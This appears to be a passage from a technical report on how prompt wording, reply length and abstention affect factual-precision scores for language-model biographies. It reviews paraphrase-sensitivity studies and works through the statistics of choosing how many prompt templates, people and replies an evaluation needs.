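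Precision fell by 2.3 points over the first extra 100 words, then by about 0.6 points per 100 words. If "Give me" made GPT-4o's biographies 30 words longer than the equivalent "Tell me", precision might fall by roughly 0.7 points for very short replies and 0.2 points for longer ones. It could fall more for weaker models, since they may run out of reliable facts sooner.

The researchers tested three explanations for the fall. One was error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to later ones. Min and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this partly explained why facts late in a biography were less accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that an unsupported fact made the next fact slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of around 0.1), but they found no significant link to facts further along.

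They also planted errors in the first sentence, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue from there. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but in the rest of the biography it was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. The continuations averaged 58.6 facts instead of 60.4. This is relevant to rewording because it shows that an early change can alter the rest of a biography while leaving its precision almost the same.

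Another possible explanation was that models become less accurate when they have more preceding text to process. The researchers asked for a 100- to 500-word section on the person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career, and scored only the career section. Its precision fell only from 92.50% to 92.26% as the early-life section grew to around 400 words. When the first section covered personal life instead, the career section's precision rose slightly.

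The remaining explanation, called facts exhaustion, is that a model uses its most reliable facts first and then less reliable ones. To test this, the researchers compared 400 words on a single topic with 200 words on each of two topics, balancing the topics across prompts. Splitting the words between two topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, precision rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. This fits the explanation well, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers could not inspect the facts stored in GPT-4o. They also ran the experiments mainly on that one model.

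One of the researchers' examples suggests that a longer biography can change facts as well as add less certain ones. The 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dates his term as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. The 200-word version says he rose to that position in 2009, which the researchers marked as unsupported.

A more informative biography can also have lower precision. Suppose one template produces 20 facts, of which 18 are supported, and another produces 30, of which 25 are supported. Precision falls from 90% to 83.3%, but the reader gets seven more supported facts, along with three more unsupported ones.

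An evaluator can credit the extra information by setting a target number of supported facts, $K$, and measuring recall against it. With $S$ supported facts out of $N$, precision is $P = S/N$, recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, and their combined score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With a target of 20 facts, the shorter reply has precision and recall of 0.9, so its F1 is 0.900. The longer reply has precision of 0.833 and recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.909, and it now scores higher. With a target of 19, however, the shorter reply still scores higher, with an F1 of 0.923. Because the target can change which reply scores higher, the evaluator should choose it before seeing the results.

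### Order and format

Because every fact counts equally, rearranging a complete biography does not change its score. Order does matter when an evaluator cuts replies short. Fadeeva and colleagues cut replies off at 256 tokens and discarded any unfinished last sentence. Two biographies that would contain the same facts in full can then lose different ones if one opens with awards and the other with childhood.

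Templates could also influence layout. "Biography" might prompt headings such as "Early life" and "Career" more often than "bio" does, although this would need testing. Headings could spread a reply over more topics, and covering more topics raised precision in the facts-exhaustion experiment. A closing summary could also raise the score by repeating safe facts. If a reply with 25 supported facts out of 30 ends by restating five supported ones, and the scorer counts them again, precision rises from 83.3% to 85.7% with no new information. Lists and fragments can also affect how the scorer splits the text into facts, which is a source of scoring error rather than a difference in the model's accuracy.

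### Abstention

Wording can also affect whether the model writes a biography at all. A refusal usually begins in the first few words, so if the model is almost equally likely to refuse or answer at that point, a small change in wording can decide whether it writes a full biography or none. This matters only for models that sometimes decline. InstructGPT almost never did in the 2023 study, probably because it had not been trained to, as Min and colleagues point out.

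Since FActScore leaves out abstentions, declining the hardest requests raises the average. For example, a model that scores 90% on each of 80 well-known people and 30% on each of 20 obscure ones would score 78% overall if it answered every request. If another template led it to decline all 20 requests about obscure people, its score would rise to 90%, although its biographies of the other 80 would be no better. Declining only five of those requests would raise the score to 80.5%.

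If abstentions count as zero, declining all 20 instead lowers the model's score from 78% to 72%, even though many users would prefer no biography to one that is 70% unsupported. Both templates score 90% when compared only on the 80 people for whom the model answered both requests. This comparison correctly shows that the wording did not affect the accuracy of those biographies, but it hides the change in how often the model answered.

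## How much rewording changes factual answers

In the studies described below, researchers reworded short factual questions, questions that call for a paragraph of explanation, and requests to name who wrote a scientific paper. None of the studies compared "Tell me a bio of [name]" with "Give me a biography of [name]" while keeping everything else the same. Average accuracy usually shifted by less than five percentage points, and sometimes by almost nothing, although many individual answers changed.

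### Asking for a paper's authors

*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like a biography test in an appendix. The researchers asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers. As in a biography, each reply contains several checkable facts about one subject, and the subjects range from famous to obscure. The error rate is the share of distinct names, across the model's list and the true list, that appear on only one of them. If the authors are Ahmed, Brown and Chen and the model names Ahmed, Brown and Diaz, two of the four distinct names are on only one list, so the error rate is 50%.

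To test the effect of wording, the study sent DeepSeek-R1 three versions of the prompt for 1,004 of the papers, with the temperature at zero to minimise sampling noise. One version was the plain prompt from the main study, another stressed care and accuracy in helping a researcher learn, and the third gave the model the persona of a seasoned expert. The average error rates were 86.4%, 86.2% and 86.8%, respectively. On the study's four other error measures, the largest shift from the plain prompt was 1.4 points.

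This is good evidence that an average can stay nearly the same after a fairly large change of wording. One variant asks for extra care, so the variants would not count as equivalent templates, but that should have made a difference more likely. However, all three prompts included the same worked examples, required the same comma-separated format and gave the model no option to decline. A biography template fixes none of these, so its wording can affect the score in more ways. The error rate was also close to its maximum. In the main study it exceeded 98% for papers with no more than two citations, so a bad wording could hardly raise it. The appendix reports averages and correlations, but not how many of the author lists changed.

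### Early tests with several wordings per fact

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a set of hand-written paraphrases covering 38 types of fact. They used it to test models that fill in a blank in a sentence, and found that the models often gave different answers when the sentence was reworded.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to models that write free text. In one of their examples, the small model Alpaca-7B correctly gives "playwright" for "William Shakespeare's job" but "boatman" for "the job of Swan of Avon is". (The second wording also tests whether the model knows Shakespeare's nickname, so it is harder as well as different.)

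They argued that a test of knowledge should average over the ways of expressing a fact. Let $s$ be the subject (Shakespeare), $r$ the relation (occupation), $o$ the answer (playwright) and $\beta_k$ one way of wording the subject and relation. The probability that the model gives the answer is then

$$P(o \mid s, r) = \sum_k P(\beta_k \mid s, r)\, P(o \mid s, r, \beta_k)$$

If two wordings are equally common, and the model answers "playwright" 60% of the time after one and 20% after the other, it answers "playwright" 40% of the time overall.

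A model can also be right by luck, such as when it says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French only because his name sounds French. Dong and colleagues therefore divided the probability of the correct answer by two baselines, one with the relation unspecified and one with the subject unspecified, and took the geometric mean of the two ratios. For example, if the probability is 40% and the baselines are 10% and 2.5%, the ratios are 4 and 16, and the score is 8.

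On 410 facts that people also assessed, this score had a rank correlation of 0.43 with their assessments, compared with 0.22 for ParaRel's measure and 0.17 for an earlier test with one wording per fact. Using more wordings probably helped, but some of the improvement may come from the correction for lucky guesses.

### How an average can stay still while answers change

Suppose that a model answers ten questions under two equivalent wordings, with these invented results:

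| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Wording B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

Accuracy is 60% under both wordings, yet four of the ten answers changed. Switching from A to B lost questions 5 and 6 and gained questions 7 and 8. If $\ell$ is the share of questions lost and $g$ the share gained, then

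$$\text{change in accuracy} = g - \ell, \qquad \text{share of answers changed} = g + \ell$$

which here gives 0% and 40%.

Researchers summarise results like these in several ways, and the choice greatly affects how stable the model looks. Expected accuracy, the average over wordings, is 60%. Strict accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right under every wording, is 40% (questions 1 to 4). Any-paraphrase accuracy, the share that it gets right under at least one wording, is 80%. A researcher could also look only at the six questions that the model got right under wording A. The model gets two of them wrong under wording B, an error rate of 33%, although its overall accuracy is no lower under B than under A.

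### Rewording questions for a model with search results

The same pattern appears in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a study of systems that fetch Wikipedia passages before answering. Its researchers generated five paraphrases of each question and compared accuracy on the original and reworded versions. An LLM judge also checked whether pairs of answers to different paraphrases gave the same information. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

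| Question set | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Agreement between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 56.0% | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| HotpotQA (short answers) | 37.0% | 36.4% | 62.5% |
| 2Wiki (several steps) | 28.0% | 25.9% | 65.5% |
| MuSiQue (several steps) | 8.0% | 8.3% | 48.2% |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 74.0% | 71.3% | 62.8% |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | 61.0% | 58.8% | 53.2% |

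The last two rows are the most relevant to biographies because their answers are usually several sentences long. Rewording lowered accuracy in those rows by 2.7 and 2.2 points. The accuracies for the original questions are all whole percentages, which would fit a sample of 100 questions per set. If the sets were that small, drops of this size could easily be due to chance.

Low agreement is less worrying for long answers than for short ones. Two explanations of why the sky is blue can both be correct while covering different points, but the judge's instructions were to mark such answers as inconsistent. Two biographies of the same person could therefore be marked inconsistent even if neither contains an error.

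Some of the disagreement also came from the search step. Rewording a question changed which passages the search returned, and the overlap between sets of passages averaged 27% to 52%, depending on the question set. When the researchers gave the model the same passages for every paraphrase, agreement rose to between 68% and 89%. The remaining disagreement came from the language model itself, which is the only source when a biography test runs without search.

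### Rewording short factual questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Some changed the vocabulary or sentence structure, and others changed the tone, for example to formal or casual. The researchers removed near copies and used two automatic checks to remove rewrites that changed the meaning. The models answered with deterministic decoding.

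The table shows some of the results for SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions with short factual answers, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

| Model and question set | Original wording | Expected | Strict | Any paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
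| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |

Expected accuracy stayed close to accuracy on the original wording. On SimpleQA, no model's average fell by more than 2.4 points, and on TruthfulQA, changes ranged from a 3.9-point drop to a 2.9-point rise.

GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA resemble the invented table. The researchers scored each question by its most common outcome across all wordings, and then by the outcome for the original wording. Accuracy was 38.4% by the first method and 38.3% by the second. Going by the published rates, about 4.3% of questions went from right to wrong and 4.4% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. On another 5% or so, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. In the most extreme case, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA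 by both methods, although the outcome changed on 23% of the questions.

Larger models were generally more consistent. Faghih and colleagues also report that letting the Qwen-3 models reason at length before answering improved consistency on average across the four question sets. But on SimpleQA, whose questions most resemble the facts in a biography, reasoning increased the share of changed outcomes in four of the six model sizes, for example from 15.0% to 20.5% in the largest. It seems plausible that reasoning helps models work out an answer more than it helps them recall a date.

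The strict figures need careful handling because they depend on the number of wordings. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering correctly under each wording, its strict accuracy would be 81% with two wordings and 43% with eight. Real outcomes are not independent, so the fall is less steep, but adding a wording can only lower strict accuracy or leave it unchanged. An evaluator should therefore not compare GPT-4.1's 25% with a strict figure from a study that used a different number of paraphrases. (For the maths problems the paper's own strict figures conflict: GPT-4.1 has 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another for the same set.)

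Faghih and colleagues interpret any-paraphrase accuracy as a sign of information the model has stored but cannot always retrieve, because a model is unlikely to guess correctly when thousands of answers are possible. But a model that is uncertain about a birth year is usually choosing among a few nearby years, and each extra attempt gives it another chance to guess correctly. The 11-point gap between GPT-4.1's original and any-paraphrase accuracy on SimpleQA is probably a mixture of stored knowledge and lucky guesses.

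In a follow-up experiment, seven models wrote their own paraphrases of a question before answering it. Six of them then gave more correct answers, which the paper presents as a partial recovery of hidden knowledge. Much of the improvement may come from answering more questions, since those six models also declined less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. The seventh model, GPT-4o, declined more often and gave fewer correct answers.

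### When rewording changes how often a model declines

Rewording SimpleQA questions also changed how often models declined to answer. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the original questions but 63.6% of the reworded ones. The rate rose by 10.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 10.2 for Qwen-3 14B and only 2.2 for GPT-4.1, and it fell by 2.5 for Llama-3 8B.

This matters for biographies because FActScore leaves out abstentions. Under the original wording, GPT-4o answered 19.8% of all questions correctly and 24.4% incorrectly, so it was right on 44.8% of the questions it attempted. Under the paraphrases, it answered 17.4% correctly and 19.1% incorrectly, so it was right on 47.7% of its attempts. Rewording lowered its accuracy over all questions by 2.4 points but raised its accuracy over attempted questions by almost 3. Evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of rewording,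 depending on which measure they used.

SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, and models decline far more of them than they do biography requests. ChatGPT declined only about 14% of requests in the 2023 biography study. Rewording should cause smaller shifts in biographies of well-known people than in SimpleQA answers, but the shifts could be considerable for obscure people, because a model is often close to declining those requests.

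### One template for every name

The averages in the retrieval study and in *Same Question, Different Answers* combine many kinds of rewrites. One question might become more formal, another more casual, and a third might begin with a different clause. A biography test instead uses the same wording for every name, which might push many replies in the same direction.

Individual wordings can change a model's accuracy even when the average across mixed rewrites stays the same. Suppose formal wordings raise accuracy by three points and casual wordings lower it by three. A study that mixes them equally will find no change in the average, but an evaluator who happens to pick a formal template will get a score three points above that average.

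Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by using every prompt on all 1,004 papers. Their result is reassuring, but it covers three prompts and one model on a task with a fixed answer format. The studies with more models and wordings are better evidence of how often individual answers change than of the effect of a single template.

### Wordings chosen to cause errors

The error rates in *Hallucination-R1* are much higher than those in the other studies. Because Yu and colleagues trained their paraphraser to cause errors, their results are close to a worst case. The researchers first selected the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form. They then counted how often one paraphrase caused an error, and how often at least one of five did. These are the results for SimpleQuestions, a set of 9,910 short factual questions:

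| Model | Correct on original wording | Error after one paraphrase | Error on at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.1% | 34.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 40.1% | 86.7% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model first answered correctly, so rewording can only lower accuracy on them. The same calculation gave a 33% error rate in the invented example, where accuracy had not changed. It works well for finding weaknesses, which was the researchers' aim, but it leaves out every question that a paraphrase turned from wrong to right.

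A later experiment in the same paper suggests how much those recoveries matter. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on paraphrases from several sources and counted all the questions, including those it had first got wrong. On SimpleQuestions, its average accuracy was 21.2% with paraphrases from their trained model and 24.5% with the near copies that Qwen3-8B produced. This gap of about three points was similar on PopQA, another set of short questions. Strict accuracy differed more in relative terms, at 6.1% against 10.8%. Even when a paraphraser is trained to cause errors, it mainly makes individual answers less consistent and lowers average accuracy much less.

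The paper's other paraphrasers were also told to use confusing styles, so their results do not show the effect of typical wording either. On TruthfulQA, one paraphrase from DeepSeek-V3, which had that instruction but no special training, led Qwen2.5-7B to a wrong answer on 50.8% of the questions it had first got right, compared with 45.5% for a paraphrase from the trained model. "Give me a biography of [name]" is much closer to the ordinary rewrites that Faghih and colleagues tested, and simpler than most of them.

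GPT-5, the strongest model in the table, was by far the steadiest. Newer models, which these experiments did not include, may be steadier still. Training can reduce prompt sensitivity, so measurements from one generation of models are a weak guide to the next. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their difficult paraphrases, its strict accuracy on SimpleQuestions rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while its any-paraphrase accuracy fell slightly, from 38.3% to 35.4%. In the retrieval study, Llama-3.1-8B was rewarded for giving similar answers to paraphrases as well as for being right, and its agreement on TriviaQA rose from 77.8% to 91.3%.

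### Rewrites that change the question

Some apparent wording effects come from paraphrases that change a question's meaning. In the retrieval study, the researchers normally gave the paraphraser the correct answer and told it to write questions with that same answer. Without the answer, it sometimes changed the meaning, for example by turning a question about a person's nationality into one about their ethnic background. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 37.0% with the original questions, 36.4% with paraphrases written with the answer provided, and 27.4% with paraphrases written without it. Comparing only the last set with the originals would have shown an apparent wording effect of almost ten points, nearly all of it due to changes in meaning.

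Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions, and the human and automatic judgements agreed on 96.9% of the SimpleQA pairs. That is good enough for measuring average accuracy, but strict accuracy is more sensitive to errors because one bad rewrite can make a whole question count as wrong. If 3.1% of rewrites were faulty and each question had eight rewrites, about a fifth of the questions would have at least one faulty rewrite.

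The researchers also repeated their analysis of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with GPT-5 as a second judge of whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The share of changed outcomes barely moved for Llama-3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%, but fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers conclude that their findings did not depend on how strict the filter was, but this holds only for the weaker models. The stricter filter left slightly fewer paraphrases per question, which may explain a little of the drop, but a good part of the strongest models' apparent instability may have come from questionable paraphrases.

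Biography tests can largely avoid this problem, because people can check a handful of templates by hand.

### From short answers to biographies

A model that answers a short question correctly may get the same fact wrong in a longer text. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, measured how often this happens. They chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half from its most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, and used a language model to help write five factual questions about each. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered each question separately and all five together in response to one combined request.

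For almost every model, between 73% and 78% of the facts were either right in both the short and long answers or wrong in both. If the two results were unrelated, a model with 45% accuracy on short answers and 40% on long ones would match on 51% of facts, so short answers do help predict long ones. But roughly a quarter of facts changed between right and wrong, usually because the model was right in the short answer and wrong in the long one. The rate of changed answers on short questions therefore doesn't reliably predict the share of biography facts that a new template would change.

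Accuracy in the combined answers also fell steadily with position, from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the growing burden of handling several requests at once, though the later questions may also have been harder. A model writing a biography can leave out facts it has low confidence in, but the combined request did not allow this, so the fall may overstate the decline in an ordinary biography.

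They also found that a model's chance of getting the next fact right rose from 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as momentum, in which each correct or wrong answer makes another like it more likely. If so, a template that changed an early fact could affect the accuracy of everything after it. However, the streaks could also reflect how well the model knows each topic, since the topics were deliberately a mix of popular and obscure. The planted-error experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that momentum is weak, because a false first sentence barely affected the accuracy of the rest of a biography.

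Facts in a biography can change together, unlike answers to separate questions. If two people share a name, one template might lead the model to write about a swimmer and another about an American football figure, changing nearly every fact. If a biography contains 40 facts, each with a 70% chance of being right, the standard deviation of its precision is about 7 percentage points when the facts are independent and about 46 when they are all right or all wrong together. Real biographies fall between these extremes, so a few biographies that change completely could move an average more than many small changes in wording or detail.

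## Choosing the number of templates and computing the result

An evaluator with a checked set of templates still has to decide how many of them to use, how many people to ask about and how many replies to collect for each prompt. Increasing any of these numbers costs money, because every extra biography contains dozens of facts to check, but each increase reduces a different kind of error.

### Splitting a score into its parts

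Let $Y_{tpr}$ be the factual precision of reply number $r$ to template $t$ about person $p$. It is a sum of five parts:

$$Y_{tpr} = \mu + \tau_t + \pi_p + (\tau\pi)_{tp} + \varepsilon_{tpr}$$

- $\mu$ is the model's average over all the people and templates that the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about.
- $\tau_t$ is the template effect, which is the same for every person.
- $\pi_p$ is the person's effect. It is usually positive for famous people and negative for obscure ones.
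- $(\tau\pi)_{tp}$ belongs to one combination of person and template, such as a wording that leads the model to the wrong Dick Hanley.
- $\varepsilon_{tpr}$ is sampling noise.

Suppose the average score is 57%, the template lowers scores by 2 points, the person's fame adds 15, a poor match between this template and this person subtracts 4, and luck adds 6. The biography then scores 72%.

Language testers have long used this approach, called generalizability theory, to separate the effects of examiners, tasks and occasions on exam marks. Two recent papers apply it to language models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated ratings of English learners' writing, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyses real benchmarks.

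Each part except $\mu$ has a variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. If the evaluator runs $T$ templates on the same $P$ people and collects $R$ replies to each prompt, the variance of the overall average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{tp}^2}{TP} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{TPR}$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and $\mu$. Only adding templates reduces the template term, and only adding people reduces the person term. Adding either reduces the term for combinations. Repeating prompts reduces only the noise term.

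*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits total variance more simply, into data variance and prediction variance. Averaging repeated replies reduces only the prediction variance. In a biography test, the data variance comes mostly from the choice of people. With one template, the wording shifts the whole test by the same amount, so it adds to neither variance, even if it makes the average very inaccurate.

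Two tests with the same average score can need different designs. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, describes a group of models that averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and one about logic. The models' scores varied less between attempts at the same question on the table set than on the logic set, but more from one question to another. An evaluator should add more people to the test if biographies behave like the table questions, but extra replies about each person are more useful if biographies behave like the logic questions.

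Min and colleagues checked how much their scores depended on the choice of people. For each of three subset sizes (40, 100 and 200), they drew 100 random subsets of the 500 people in their automatic study. The scores varied little and the ranking mostly stayed the same. Every subset used the prompt "Tell me a bio of [name]", so $\tau_t$ was constant and could not add to the variation. They also drew evenly from their twenty groups of people, so every subset had the same share of obscure names and the person term was smaller than it would be in a simple random sample.

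### A worked design

Take invented standard deviations of 2 points for templates, 20 for people, 6 for person-template combinations and 8 for sampling noise. The variances are 4, 400, 36 and 64. With one template, 500 people and one reply each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{4}{1} + \frac{400}{500} + \frac{36}{500} + \frac{64}{500} = 5.0$$

and the standard error is $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.24 points. The table compares this with other designs. "Divided" means that each person gets only one of the templates, chosen at random.

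| Design | Biographies to score | Standard error of the average | Standard error of the difference between two templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template, 500 people | 500 | 2.24 | – |
| One template, 5,000 people | 5,000 | 2.02 | – |
| 500 people divided among five templates | 500 | 1.34 | 3.16 |
| All 500 people on all five templates | 2,500 | 1.28 | 0.63 |
| 2,500 people divided among five templates | 2,500 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

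Using ten times as many people with one template barely reduces the standard error, because the template accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance. Dividing the original 500 people among five templates reduces the standard error by 40% without requiring more biographies.

The usual confidence interval does not reflect this. An evaluator with one template would calculate the standard error from the scatter of the 500 scores, get 1.0, and report a 95% interval of about ±2 points. Under these assumptions, this interval would contain $\mu$ only 62% of the time. With 5,000 people, the interval would narrow to ±0.6 points and contain $\mu$ only 24% of the time.

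Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two replies is better. An LLM judge with a single prompt scored samples of these contests. The standard 95% intervals were reasonably reliable for samples of 100 contests, but for samples of 2,000, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts in the study.

The full crossing, in which every person gets every template, is hardly better than the divided design for estimating the average, but it is much better for comparing templates. Any two templates are used with the same 500 people, so the person effects cancel and the variance of the difference is $2 \times (36 + 64)/500 = 0.4$. In the divided design, each template is used with a different 100 people, so the variance is $2 \times (400 + 36 + 64)/100 = 10$. A true difference of two points would be easy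 to detect with the full crossing but very hard to detect with the divided design.

An evaluator who only wants a score that depends less on one wording should therefore divide the people among the templates. If they can afford 2,500 biographies and have enough names, 2,500 people with one template each are better for this purpose than 500 people with five. They should assign people to templates at random within each fame band, so that no template gets more than its share of obscure people. An evaluator who wants to know whether "Give me" and "Tell me" differ needs the full crossing, which uses every template for every person. With 500 people and five templates, human checking at the 2023 price of $4 per biography would cost $2,000 for the divided design and $10,000 for the full crossing.

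These results depend on the template standard deviation, which nobody has measured for near-identical biography requests. If it were 0.5 points instead of 2, one template with 500 people would have a standard error of 1.12, and dividing the people among five templates would lower it only to 1.02. Messing's test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, found a small effect. Average accuracy under four wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average.

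Messing left out a fifth wording, which failed the equivalence check because it did not tell models to answer with a letter. Many replies to it were cut off before the answer. If Messing had included it and marked those replies wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

### If the list of people is fixed

The calculations above treat the 500 people as a sample from a larger population. An evaluator might instead care only about the score on these 500 names, for instance to check whether a new version of a model does better on the same list. NIST calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy."

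When the list of people is fixed, the choice of people adds no error to the average, so the person term drops out. The standard errors become 2.05 for one template, 1.00 for the divided design and 0.92 for the full crossing. This strengthens the case for using several templates, because the template term now accounts for most of the remaining error.

Fixing the list does not make the divided design suitable for comparing templates. People are still assigned to templates at random, and the standard error of the difference stays at about 3.1. In the full crossing, the standard error falls from 0.63 to 0.51 because only sampling noise remains.

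The templates can be fixed too. If the question is how a model does on these 500 names with exactly "Tell me a bio of [name]", the only error is sampling noise, and the standard error is 0.36. The usual formula would give 1.0, overstating the uncertainty. NIST reports this problem with the simple average on a set of graduate-level science questions, where some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions.

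Kishore shows that treating three LLM judges as the only judges of interest raised a reliability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98 in simulated data, but the higher figure doesn't apply to other judges. Similarly, an evaluator who treats five templates as fixed can report a narrower interval, but only for those five.

Even when people are sampled at random, the score generalises only to the population they were sampled from. A score on Min and colleagues' evenly spread list would be a poor guide to accuracy on the people users typically ask about.

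### Why each prompt needs more than one reply

Suppose a model's replies about one person score 70% with "Tell me" and 59% with "Give me". In the worked example, two replies to the same prompt would typically differ by that much, because the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $8\sqrt{2}$, or about 11 points. With one reply about one person from each of five templates, sampling noise alone would produce an average gap of about 19 points between the highest and lowest scores.

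Averaging over 500 people reduces the noise but does not show how much remains. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) says that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor". With one reply per prompt, the full crossing gives only the sum of the variance from person-template combinations and the variance from noise, which is 100 in this example. The combinations could contribute 36 and the noise 64, or the combinations all 100.

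Repeated replies make it possible to separate the parts. The variance among replies to the same prompt estimates the noise. The evaluator then averages the replies for each prompt, and subtracts the person's average and the template's average. What remains varies because of person-template combinations and leftover noise, and subtracting the leftover noise gives the variance of the combinations. Finally, the variance among the template averages estimates the template variance, after a correction:

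$$\hat{\sigma}_t^2 = s_t^2 - \frac{\hat{\sigma}_{tp}^2 + \hat{\sigma}_e^2/R}{P}$$

Here $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the template averages. If $s_t^2$ is 4.2 in the full crossing with one reply per prompt, the correction is $100/500 = 0.2$ and the template variance is 4.0. One reply per prompt is enough for this step because the correction uses only the total of 100. The correction matters more in a small test. With 25 people it would be $100/25 = 4$, as large as the template variance. The estimated template variance can even be negative, which means the data show no sign of a template effect beyond chance.

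Only some of the prompts need repeating. Generating a second reply for 100 of the 500 people under each of the five templates adds 500 biographies to the 2,500. The resulting 500 pairs of replies are enough to estimate the standard deviation of the noise to within a few per cent.

Repeating the same prompts does little to make the average more precise. Collecting five replies to each of 500 prompts from one template would lower the standard error only from 2.24 to 2.21, while spreading 2,500 biographies over five templates would lower it to 1.28. In Kishore's simulation, judging each text five times with one prompt raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while judging it once with each of four prompts raised it to 0.84. Agreement between repeated runs stayed above 0.9, so an evaluator who checked only that would have overestimated how reliable the ratings were.

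Greedy decoding hides this variation without removing its cause, as Messing notes. When two tokens are nearly tied, the choice between them is fixed for each person and template, so the model above counts its effect as part of the person-template combination. This effect still averages out over many people, but for a single person, a gap between two greedy replies may be no more meaningful than a gap between two randomly sampled ones.

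### How many templates are enough

If the template standard deviation were known, the number of templates would follow from the precision required. To keep the error from wording within a margin $m$ in 90% of cases, an evaluator needs about

$$T \ge \left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma_t}{m}\right)^2$$

A margin of one point requires 2 templates if $\sigma_t$ is 0.7, 11 if it is 2, and 44 if it is 4.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate $\sigma_t$ from the templates, and a handful of them gives only a rough estimate. If five templates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7. Ten templates narrow the range to between 1.4 and 3.7. Kishore got an equally wide interval from four prompts and recommends six to ten checked paraphrases, which take little effort to write. Kishore also warns that near-identical paraphrases hide the variance due to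 wording. Eight templates that differ only in "bio" and "biography" would be little help in estimating how much users' ordinary rewordings matter.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, propose a way to find the number by experiment:

1. Choose a margin of error and a confidence level. They suggest one percentage point and 90%.
2. Define the set of acceptable rewordings.
3. Run one fairly cheap reference model on a large number of them, such as 100, and treat the average and variance over all 100 as the truth. Then draw many smaller subsets and find the smallest size at which nearly all subsets stay within the margin for both quantities.
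4. Run every other model on a random subset of that size, and report the distribution of scores.

They tried this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on MMLU, SimpleQA and a set of graduate-level science questions. The standard deviation across rewordings ranged from under 1 point to about 7, depending on the model and the questions. Some rewordings could also change the layout, such as the labels for the answer options, so changing only a verb may cause less variation. The small Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many rewordings as the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so testing a cheap model may show how many rewordings are enough for an expensive one. However, this comparison covered only one model family, and the number needed did vary between models.

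The method draws its subsets from the same 100 rewordings that define the true value, so a subset of 90 will always match that value closely and a subset of 100 will match it exactly. If the method gives a number near 100, the number of rewordings actually needed is probably higher.

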